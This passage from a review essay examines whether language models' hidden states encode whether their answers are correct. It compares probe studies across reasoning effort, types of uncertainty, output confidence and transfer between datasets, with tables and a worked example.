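In the smaller Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues' features separated known from unknown names increasingly well up to about layer 9 of 26, after which the separation levelled off. The features that worked for all four types of entity were also in the middle layers.

The correctness direction was weak in early layers, and in most models it stopped improving about halfway through the layers. The best layer for trivia was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 18 of 36 in Ministral 8B. It came later in Qwen 2.5 7B (22 of 28), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (44 of 64) and Llama 3.3 70B (76 of 80). These layers aren't always best for other subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on arithmetic at layer 76 but 0.98 at layer 32, although the second figure is inflated because the layer was picked by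 its score on the test questions.

Familiarity with a name therefore seems to emerge somewhat before the signal that predicts correctness. That order makes sense if a model recognises an entity before retrieving the fact, but the measurements come from different models, so they don't establish the order.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used hidden states from slightly later in the text, at the first token of the answer. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hidden states from six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an average accuracy of about 74%, while always choosing the more common outcome would have scored 57% to 74%, depending on the model. Here AUROC rose with depth, and at the best layer it ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. Features computed from the next-token probabilities implied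 by each layer did better, at 0.75 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues describe the hidden states as nearly as good, which is fair for accuracy in some models but not for AUROC. For Llama 2 13B, AUROC was 0.63 with hidden states and 0.85 with the probability features.

### Before, during and after reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer straight away. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, so a probe applied at the end of the question has to predict whether the answer will be correct before the model has worked it out.

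Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states to predict whether models would solve mathematics and programming problems. The probes worked well for models that reason only briefly. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on mathematics, compared with 0.64 for a predictor using the words of the question. So the hidden states contain a usable signal about whether the model will solve a mathematical problem, if the probe is trained on such problems.

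OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort, so researchers can vary how much a single model reasons. The table shows results when the model's answer was the most common of five samples.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe, AUROC | Non-linear probe, AUROC | Words of the question, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.866 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 0.914 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
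| High | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe got worse as accuracy rose. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that a model can't estimate its confidence in advance if it can't predict where its reasoning will lead. The non-linear probe recovered to 0.76, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort, in a form that a linear probe misses.

The recovery is doubtful because these figures average three sets of problems, one of which has just 30 questions. At high effort the model got about 93% of those right, so a third of the average depends on roughly two wrong answers. The decline looks real, because it also appears on a larger set of almost 3,000 competition problems, where the probes predicted the model's success rate. Between low and high effort, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the non-linear probe's fell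 from 0.44 to 0.11.

Prediction becomes easier once the reasoning is under way. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. They split the written reasoning into pieces that each ended in a provisional answer. They then trained a small probe, often linear, to predict from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece whether that answer was right. On new questions from the same set, the AUROC was above 0.7 in nearly every case and above 0.9 in the best. The ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

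The hidden states held some information about whether the provisional answer would be correct before the model had written it. In an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through each piece and 69% at the halfway point, and it peaked at 79% near the end.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, among responses that had not yet stated an answer, a probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Across different questions, some other predictors that used only the visible text did as well as those that used hidden states.

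When Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on a different subject from the one it was trained on, its calibration transferred less well than its ability to separate correct from incorrect answers. A probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81 on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, slightly above the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself. But the logic-puzzle probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe.

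The signal was also much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without training in long reasoning, so it may not come entirely from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. But the two models wrote very different kinds of solution, and some answers may be easier to judge after a long check than after a short attempt.

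Reasoning models don't seem to make full use of the information in their hidden states about whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough that a provisional answer was correct, which saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. The models could have stopped there themselves if they had acted on the same information.

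*ChainSearch* (2026) directly tested the signal's influence in small models trained from scratch on a search task. Correctness was linearly decodable from the hidden states, but shifting them along the corresponding direction did not reliably improve the reasoning. The models may still use the signal, because shifting a direction that only registers how well the reasoning is going would not improve the reasoning. A better test would be whether the shift affects the model's stated confidence or the points at which it backtracks or stops.

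## Whether the signal reflects knowledge, question difficulty or output probabilities

A probe can predict which answers are right without detecting what the model knows. If some questions are harder than others, a probe can get a good AUROC by recognising the hard ones. It could also be recovering a confidence that anyone can compute from the model's output probabilities, or registering uncertainty because many continuations are good rather than because the model lacks knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a probe with a text embedding of the question, which rules out only some of these explanations.

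### Ignorance or a free choice

A model could be equally unsure of the next token after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has only one right continuation, and after "Vänern is", which has many good ones. More knowledge would reduce its uncertainty only in the first case. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's hidden states distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

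"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" uses a much larger model as a stand-in for the true next-word probabilities, which are unknown for ordinary text. Where the small model is unsure and the large one is confident, the paper counts the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Where both are unsure, it counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning that the text itself is unpredictable. The paper then trains linear probes on the small model's hidden states to predict whether the large model will be confident.

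The two models' entropies correlate strongly, so a probe could do well by detecting only the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, roughly equivalent to a choice between four to eight equally likely tokens. The large model's entropy had to be either close to zero or nearly the same as the small model's. They also balanced the two classes so that a probe could not predict the class from the preceding token. The table compares the AUROC of probes trained only on Wikipedia articles with that of the small model's entropy.

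| Small and large model | Entropy, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance because they exclude intermediate cases. When the researchers included those cases and split the tokens at a large-model entropy of 1 bit, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 0.93 to 0.83, still far better than the 0.58 from using the small model's entropy.

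They also tried a method with no probe. They showed the small model the prompt completed with one of its own guesses, followed by the bare prompt again, and measured how readily it copied the guess. They expected more copying where the uncertainty was epistemic, because the earlier text could then supply a missing fact. The amount of copying predicted the large model's confidence with an AUROC of about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but barely better than chance for the Pythia models (0.53 to 0.54). This is some evidence that LLaMA's behaviour depends on whether its uncertainty is epistemic, but it gives no such evidence for Pythia.

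The weak point of the design is its use of a large model as a stand-in for full knowledge. Facts that neither model has learned count as aleatoric, and Ahdritz and colleagues admit that this class is a catch-all. The large model can also be confident about an arbitrary phrase because it has memorised the passage, which is why the Wikipedia articles were all newer than the LLaMA models' training data. Another problem is that the probe may only detect that a date or a name comes next. Its transfer from encyclopedia articles to code is evidence against the crudest versions of this explanation. But even the first layer of Pythia 1.4B held enough information for the task, and a probe at that depth may be using little more than patterns in the words.

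A signal of this sort would have helped GPT-3. Its probabilities might be spread equally widely over possible answers to "name any prime below 208" and to a subtraction it cannot do, but its confidence should be high only for the prime. However, the fact that a question has one right answer doesn't show whether the model has found it. Among such questions, where nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic, the signal would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

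### How much the output already shows

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is output confidence. The study used linear probes to predict the loss on each token of Wikipedia text. It then computed the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the probability of the top token and the length of the hidden-state vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these controls reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, they reduced it by 60.3% on average, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%.

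The signal beyond output confidence varied widely between models. It was 0.31 in Mistral 7B and 0.29 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. In the Pythia family, whose models share their training data, it was about 0.10 in the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the others. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it started at 0.30 and fell to about 0.10 during training, even as the model's predictions improved. So if pretraining creates this signal, further pretraining can also remove it.

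The 60.3% figure cannot be applied to the correctness of answers, however. A token's loss is computed from the probability the model gave it, so loss is almost bound to be strongly linked to output confidence. A high loss may also mean only that the writer chose an unusual word where many others would have fit. Results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the choice between loss and correctness as the target could matter a lot. Carmichael found almost no signal in it beyond output confidence, while the correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia in a model of the same name. Either that direction mostly tracks output confidence, or the hidden states contain information about correctness that they lack about token loss.

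In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared a correctness direction with the output on the same questions, in 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They computed the direction as the difference of means between right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction scored 3.4 to 26.0 points below the best method based on the option letters in all 36 pairs of model and test. Its AUROC was also lower than the output's in every model. Logistic regression did no better than the difference of means, and with 200 labelled questions the gap was still 8.2 to 12.8 points. On these tests, the direction looks like a noisy copy of the model's own choice of answer.

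TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, was the exception. On these questions the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but it had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction computed from the answers alone recovered 96% of that accuracy and also worked on plain true and false statements. The hidden states of the smaller models apparently encode that a popular belief is false even when the output favours it. This knowledge doesn't show in the output, but it is about whether a sentence is true, and a model could have it without any estimate of its own reliability.

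### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Inside-Out*. They asked three models about 1,700 facts of four kinds: who someone's spouse is, who made a product, which label an artist records for and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. Their measure of knowledge is

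K = share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer scores higher

K is an AUROC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. Three of the scores compared using K come from the output: the probability of the answer's text, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The fourth comes from a linear probe on the hidden states for the question and answer together.

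The probe had the highest K for every model and every kind of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, with leads of 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the lead was 12.5%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and its P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

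Armstrong and colleagues' direction also beat the probability of the answer's full text, in 34 of 36 cases, so the two studies agree on that comparison. But that probability depends heavily on wording, as the driving-exam example showed, so beating it is not very impressive. The studies disagree mainly about what happens when the prompt asks the model to judge or choose.

Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. With lettered options, the model sees all the candidates together and chooses between them directly, whereas P(True) assesses one answer at a time. The probe in *Inside-Out* was also trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question it was tested on, while P(True) had no training. Armstrong and colleagues used only 50 questions to find their direction, which must account for some of its poor performance, but a gap remained at 200, which suggests that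 the small sample is not the whole explanation. Counting ties as failures also penalises scores that cluster near 1, as P(True) scores did for the Volvo. Gemma and Mistral contribute most to the average of 40%. The disagreement is much smaller for Llama and Qwen, and nobody has explained why the models differ.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case where a model's output logits held most of the knowledge missing from its answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures it had not seen, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" separated them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.89 and no training. The "YES" logit was always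 higher, but the gap tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions. Moving the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, in much the same way. They moved the average gap from far on the "YES" side to almost exactly zero but changed the order of the conclusions fairly little. Fifty examples may have helped GPT-3 in the same way.

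In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the probe's lead over the logits shrank to about 0.01. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this well for their logic task, where the premises are in the prompt, but less well for obscure facts that a model has to recall. A misplaced threshold also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged.

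### Comparing answers to the same question

Another strength of *Inside-Out* is that question difficulty cannot explain its results, because K only compares answers to the same question. Most studies of correctness compare answers to different questions, where difficulty matters a lot.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.90. It gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that if a model often errs on history questions, a probe can learn to recognise them and then wrongly predict that the model knows nothing about Lincoln.

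The visible text of an answer can also help to predict whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and found that ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95 with the text features and 0.82 with hidden states. That model's mistakes were often fragments or unfinished conclusions, which are easy to spot. When correctness was predicted before the model answered, four simple features, including the number of premises, outperformed every hidden-state probe on unfamiliar logical structures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that in long reasoning, too, the length of the text and the form of the answer help to predict success.

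*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied both kinds of comparison to the same probe. On its first set of logic questions, the hidden states after 48 tokens of reasoning seemed far more informative than token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the baseline combined token confidence with measures of difficulty such as prompt length and proof depth. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states had 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

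The probe did better at comparing answers to the same question. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the question features. So the signal reflects more than question difficulty, at least on this task.

The signal may not reflect knowledge either. A simple classifier using the words of the same 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%. In a larger collection of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner than the right one. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where it did and in 52% of the rest, so it seems to have detected that the model was about to answer soon. The within-question figure was 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

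### Another model's hidden states

The within-question test doesn't apply to a probe at the end of the question, because the probe's input is the same whatever answer follows. A different control for these probes is to check whether another model's hidden states predict the answering model's success just as well. If they do, the probe may be reading nothing specific to the answering model.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own. Gemma was the partial exception, and its hidden states were also unusually good at predicting other models' success.

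However, the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. An outside model's estimate of its own success could therefore also predict the answering model's success. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions as before, then scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model added to the comparison, probes on a model's own hidden states now outperformed those on an outside model's by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA (averaged over layers). This advantage appeared roughly a third of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which is consistent with it coming from retrieving the fact. On mathematics, there was no advantage at any layer.

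The size of the factual lead is hard to interpret because the outside probe may rely on the outside model's own chance of success. If it does, it will predict wrongly on the questions where the two models differ, and those errors will account for some of the lead. But even these errors require at least one of the models to represent something particular to itself, so the result is still evidence that such signals exist for facts.

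The lack of a lead on mathematics matters more here, because GPT-3's questions were arithmetic. It means that confidence based on general difficulty could have worked about as well for GPT-3 as confidence based on self-knowledge. It doesn't quite show that a model has no estimate of its own success on mathematics. If models find the same problems hard, even a good estimate from inside the model would do no better than one from outside.

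### Reports that the input could explain

A similar problem affects experiments in which models report on their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined some of these experiments. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by their position along a chosen direction in a model's hidden states. They showed the model labelled examples from each group and asked it to label new sentences. Models did this better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that models can monitor their own activity.

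Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them. When the direction was the one along which the hidden states varied most, these classifiers were typically at least as accurate as the model's own labels. When the direction came from a probe for ethical violations, the model might simply have been judging the ethics of each sentence. To check this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethics labels before fitting the probe, which still gives a definite direction in the hidden states, but one with no meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

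Some researchers propose testing introspection with labels that depend on the hidden states and cannot be predicted from the input alone. Strictly speaking, no label meets this condition in a model without randomness, because the hidden states are computed from the input. So the condition has to mean that a reasonably simple predictor, without the model's weights, cannot recover the label.

The shuffled test is also very demanding. A model could have learned to report its confidence without being able to report its position along an arbitrary direction, so failing this test is only weak evidence about the GPT-3 hypothesis. The input-only classifier is the more useful control. Lin and colleagues' difficulty rules were an early version of it, based on a handful of hand-made features. A current version should use the best available predictor that takes only the question and answer as input.

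Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a separate process whose subject is the model's own computation. Reading a signal out of the hidden states is not enough, since a model does that whenever it classifies the sentiment of a review. The GPT-3 hypothesis requires only a usable signal and a readout, not introspection in this sense.

### If the signal were only output confidence

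Less of the signal remains after controls than the raw AUROCs suggest. For obscure facts, hidden states rank answers better than the output scores researchers have tried, by a wide margin in some models and a narrow one in others. Probes also find a small signal on factual questions that seems specific to the model. For mathematics and logic, most of what probes find can also be obtained from the output, the question or the visible text.

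If the signal reflected only output probabilities, a weaker form of the hypothesis would still hold. These probabilities exist before any confidence training, and in base models they are fairly well calibrated when answers are grouped by meaning. Training a model to put them into words would therefore teach it to report something it already had.

Even a stated confidence that only reflected output probabilities would require an internal representation. After each step, the decoding procedure feeds the chosen token back to the model without its probability. To state a confidence after the answer, the model has to recover that information from the hidden states at earlier positions or compute it again. The probe results make it likely that those hidden states contain the information.

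If the signal is the probability of the answer's exact text, it could account for confidence in short answers to questions with one solution, but not in answers to the multi-answer questions. If it is a judgement of the finished answer, like P(True), it should in principle account for both. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiment such a judgement did not rise with accuracy, and GPT-3's indirect logit was badly calibrated on the multi-answer questions. Neither measure accounts for the rise in GPT-3's stated confidence, so the model must have used something else as well. It might have used a signal like the one Ahdritz and colleagues found, which separates questions with many acceptable answers from questions with one, or equally the wording of the questions, some of which asked GPT-3 to "name any" number of a certain kind.

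## Whether the same signal works for different kinds of question

For calibration to carry over from subtraction to prime numbers, GPT-3's internal signal must have the same form and meaning in both. Researchers can test the form directly by training a probe on one kind of question and checking whether it still ranks right answers above wrong ones on another. Probes usually do much worse on the new kind of question. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, though less conclusive than it first appears.

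### One direction per dataset

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, ran this test on 16 datasets covering factual questions, common sense, school science, mathematical word problems, questions with lists as answers, and code. They used six base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For every dataset and layer, they fitted a logistic regression to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer would be correct.

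On their own datasets, the probes did moderately well. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 58% on GSM8K to 76% on several factual sets, with an average of 69%. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 67% and 68%, so size made almost no difference. Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, which is the right baseline only if correct and incorrect answers are equally common. They give no error bars because, they say, the study is large. But each figure comes from a single test set, and some of these sets are probably small, since three different models score exactly 0.750 on the same one.

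A probe's accuracy usually fell close to chance on datasets it wasn't trained on, and most pairs of probe directions were nearly orthogonal. Mathematics was an exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions from three sets of word problems worked on each other's questions, sometimes as well as a set's own direction. Directions also transferred to some extent between sets of factual questions. The paper concludes that models learn several types of uncertainty.

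The transfer results come from late layers (26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 27 of 32 in Mistral 7B), although Mistral's probes were most accurate at layer 17. Using late layers probably understates how well the directions can transfer. Directions transferred better in the instruction-tuned Llama, but those results come from layer 15, so some of the improvement could be due to the layer rather than instruction tuning.

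Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern with seven datasets, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Their probes used the hidden state at the end of the answer. Three sets of general factual questions transferred to one another, while biology questions and two mathematics sets stayed isolated. Most cosines between probe directions were below 0.5. The highest was above 0.7, between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both sets of general questions. Armstrong and colleagues also found that directions from different knowledge benchmarks agreed.

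Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that leaves most of the 3,584 numbers in the hidden state unused. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, while the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair shared over 30%. But low overlap is weak evidence of separate signals, because if several numbers carry the same information, two sparse probes may each use a different one.

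Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well a probe transferred was 0.59. This accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer, although Azizian and colleagues call the geometry the cause of the poor transfer. Cosine similarity also cannot explain why transfer is better in one direction than the other, because it is the same in both. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) reports such a difference for Llama 2 7B. A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, while one trained on SQuAD had 0.67 on TriviaQA.

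Ha and Vo also trained random-forest probes on a middle layer for three multiple-choice sets: MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension) and SWAG (commonsense completion of a described scene). The table shows the probes' AUROC.

| Training set | Llama 2: MMLU | Llama 2: RACE | Llama 2: SWAG | Mistral: MMLU | Mistral: RACE | Mistral: SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
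| RACE | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| SWAG | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Answer format cannot explain why the results for SWAG differ from those for the other two sets, because all three use single-letter answers. Transfer between SWAG and the other sets also depended on the model, with almost none in Llama 2 but a fair amount in Mistral.

### Why orthogonal directions can still share a signal

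A small example shows why nearly orthogonal directions do not prove that the signals are separate. Suppose a hidden state has three features, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The first averages +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones on two datasets, A and B. The second averages +3 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones on A, but is pure noise on B. The third is pure noise on A and averages +3 and −3 on B.

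The best linear probe weights each feature by how well it separates the classes, which gives

w_A = (1, 3, 0) and w_B = (1, 0, 3)

cosine = (1 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

On its own dataset, each probe is almost perfect. When the probe from A is applied to B, right and wrong answers differ by 2 on average, all of it from the shared feature. The noise has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) = √10, mostly from the feature that means nothing on B. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

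AUROC = Φ(2 / (√2 × √10)) = Φ(0.45) ≈ 0.67

The shared feature alone would have given Φ(2 / √2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92.

So an experimenter would find two nearly orthogonal directions and an AUROC that drops from almost 1 to 0.67, even though the datasets share a highly predictive signal. The probe gives that signal little weight because a better one was available during training.

More varied training data would help. If a linear discriminant is fitted to equal amounts of data from k such datasets, each with its own private feature, it gives weight 1 to the shared feature and 3/k to each private one. Its AUROC on a new dataset is then

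Φ(√2 / √(1 + 9/k))

which is 0.67 for one training set, 0.73 for two, 0.81 for six and 0.88 for twenty.

This changes how to interpret three further tests by Azizian and colleagues. They trained a probe on six datasets, and it did substantially worse on the seventh than that dataset's own probe. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best combination of the six separate directions, but this also did worse than the dataset's own probe. A single probe trained on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up the seven separate probes, and both were slightly worse than each dataset's own. They took these results as support for orthogonality.

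But the example with a shared feature gives the same pattern. Adding up the separate probes produces exactly the direction that pooled training finds. With seven datasets, that direction has an AUROC of 0.98 on each, slightly below that of the dataset's own probe. The best combination of six datasets' directions reaches 0.81 on the seventh. The tests therefore show that no single direction contains everything the probes use, but they don't rule out a weaker component that all the datasets share.

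Azizian and colleagues also use a loose standard for "nearly orthogonal". A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. That figure is too strict a standard, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which can raise the cosine between unrelated probes. Even so, cosines of 0.3 or 0.4 would suggest overlap.

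### Five degrees of shift

Earlier studies disagreed about how well probes transfer, partly because they tested different things. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) surveyed these studies in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found that no two used the same combination of new test sets, and that nearly half had no strong baseline based on the model's output probabilities. To compare methods fairly, Stacey and colleagues built an evaluation framework, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes. They kept the training set at 1,800 examples and varied how closely it resembled the test data.

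Their main score is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Reject a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least certain, and record the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

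A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, a random one has a PRR of 0 on average, and a negative PRR is worse than random. Suppose a score ranks two right and two wrong answers, from least to most certain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. As the least certain answers are rejected one at a time, the average accuracy of the rest goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00. For the oracle it goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, and for random rejection it stays at 0.50 on average. These accuracies sum to 2.67 for the score, 3.17 for the oracle and 2.00 for random rejection, so the PRR is (2.67 − 2.00) / (3.17 − 2.00) = 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. Like AUROC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, but it also works when answers can be partly right.

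The table gives the average PRR on three sets of short-answer questions. The probe is a small neural network whose input is the hidden states of a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its answer. It needs no training, so its score is the same in every row.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: sequence probability | Gemma-2-9B: probe | Gemma-2-9B: sequence probability |
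|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

In Llama, the probe beats sequence probability only on the dataset it was trained on. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven probe-based methods on these questions, and only one beat sequence probability under any kind of shift. That method, which itself includes sequence probability, scored 0.59 in Llama when trained on many related datasets.

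The decline is uneven. Training on a single dataset from the same task gave worse results than training on a different task, where the probe had seen only summaries of news articles or conversations. This is partly due to chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, probes trained on a different task averaged 0.22 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the seed in the main results. The overall decline is much larger than this noise, but the order of the lower rows may not mean much.

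Some of the fall also comes from how the researchers marked the answers. They mostly used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. When a language model judged the answers instead, the Llama probe scored 0.68 when trained on the dataset it was tested on and 0.48 when trained on several datasets from the other task, so it kept 71% of its score, compared with 56% under AlignScore. On one set of science questions, a probe trained only on summaries scored 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a probe trained on the science questions, which suggests that the two tasks have something in common.

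On long answers, probes barely transferred between datasets. The Llama probe scored 0.32 on its own dataset and between 0.03 and 0.12 on others. Sequence probability scored −0.01 on long answers, so it isn't a universal signal either.

### What changes between datasets

To find out why probes fail, Stacey and colleagues projected hidden states onto two dimensions chosen to predict correctness on the training data. Better and worse answers partly separated when the training and test data came from the same dataset. They separated less when the training data came from many other datasets, and largely overlapped when it came from a different task. But a new probe trained on each dataset could still predict correctness on that dataset, so the researchers conclude that the information remains in the hidden states and that its relation to correctness changes.

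In terms of the earlier derivation, this is mainly a failure of form. PRR measures ranking, so a wrong threshold or badly scaled confidence could not have lowered it. However, this does not show whether the signal moved to a new direction or the probe relied on local signals instead of a shared one, as in the example with three features.

Design choices that barely affect performance on the original dataset can matter a lot for transfer. The next table gives PRR averaged over both models and three datasets, one of which has long answers.

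| Probe | Same dataset | Many other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over answer tokens | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Linear, middle layer, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, middle layer, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

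The first three probes are neural networks. A linear probe trained by gradient descent transferred about as well as the neural network, but one fitted by exact least squares did much worse. With 1,800 examples and about 4,000 weights, least squares can fit the training labels perfectly, including any patterns specific to them. Some failures to transfer therefore reflect how researchers fit the probes, and do not show that the model lacks a common signal.

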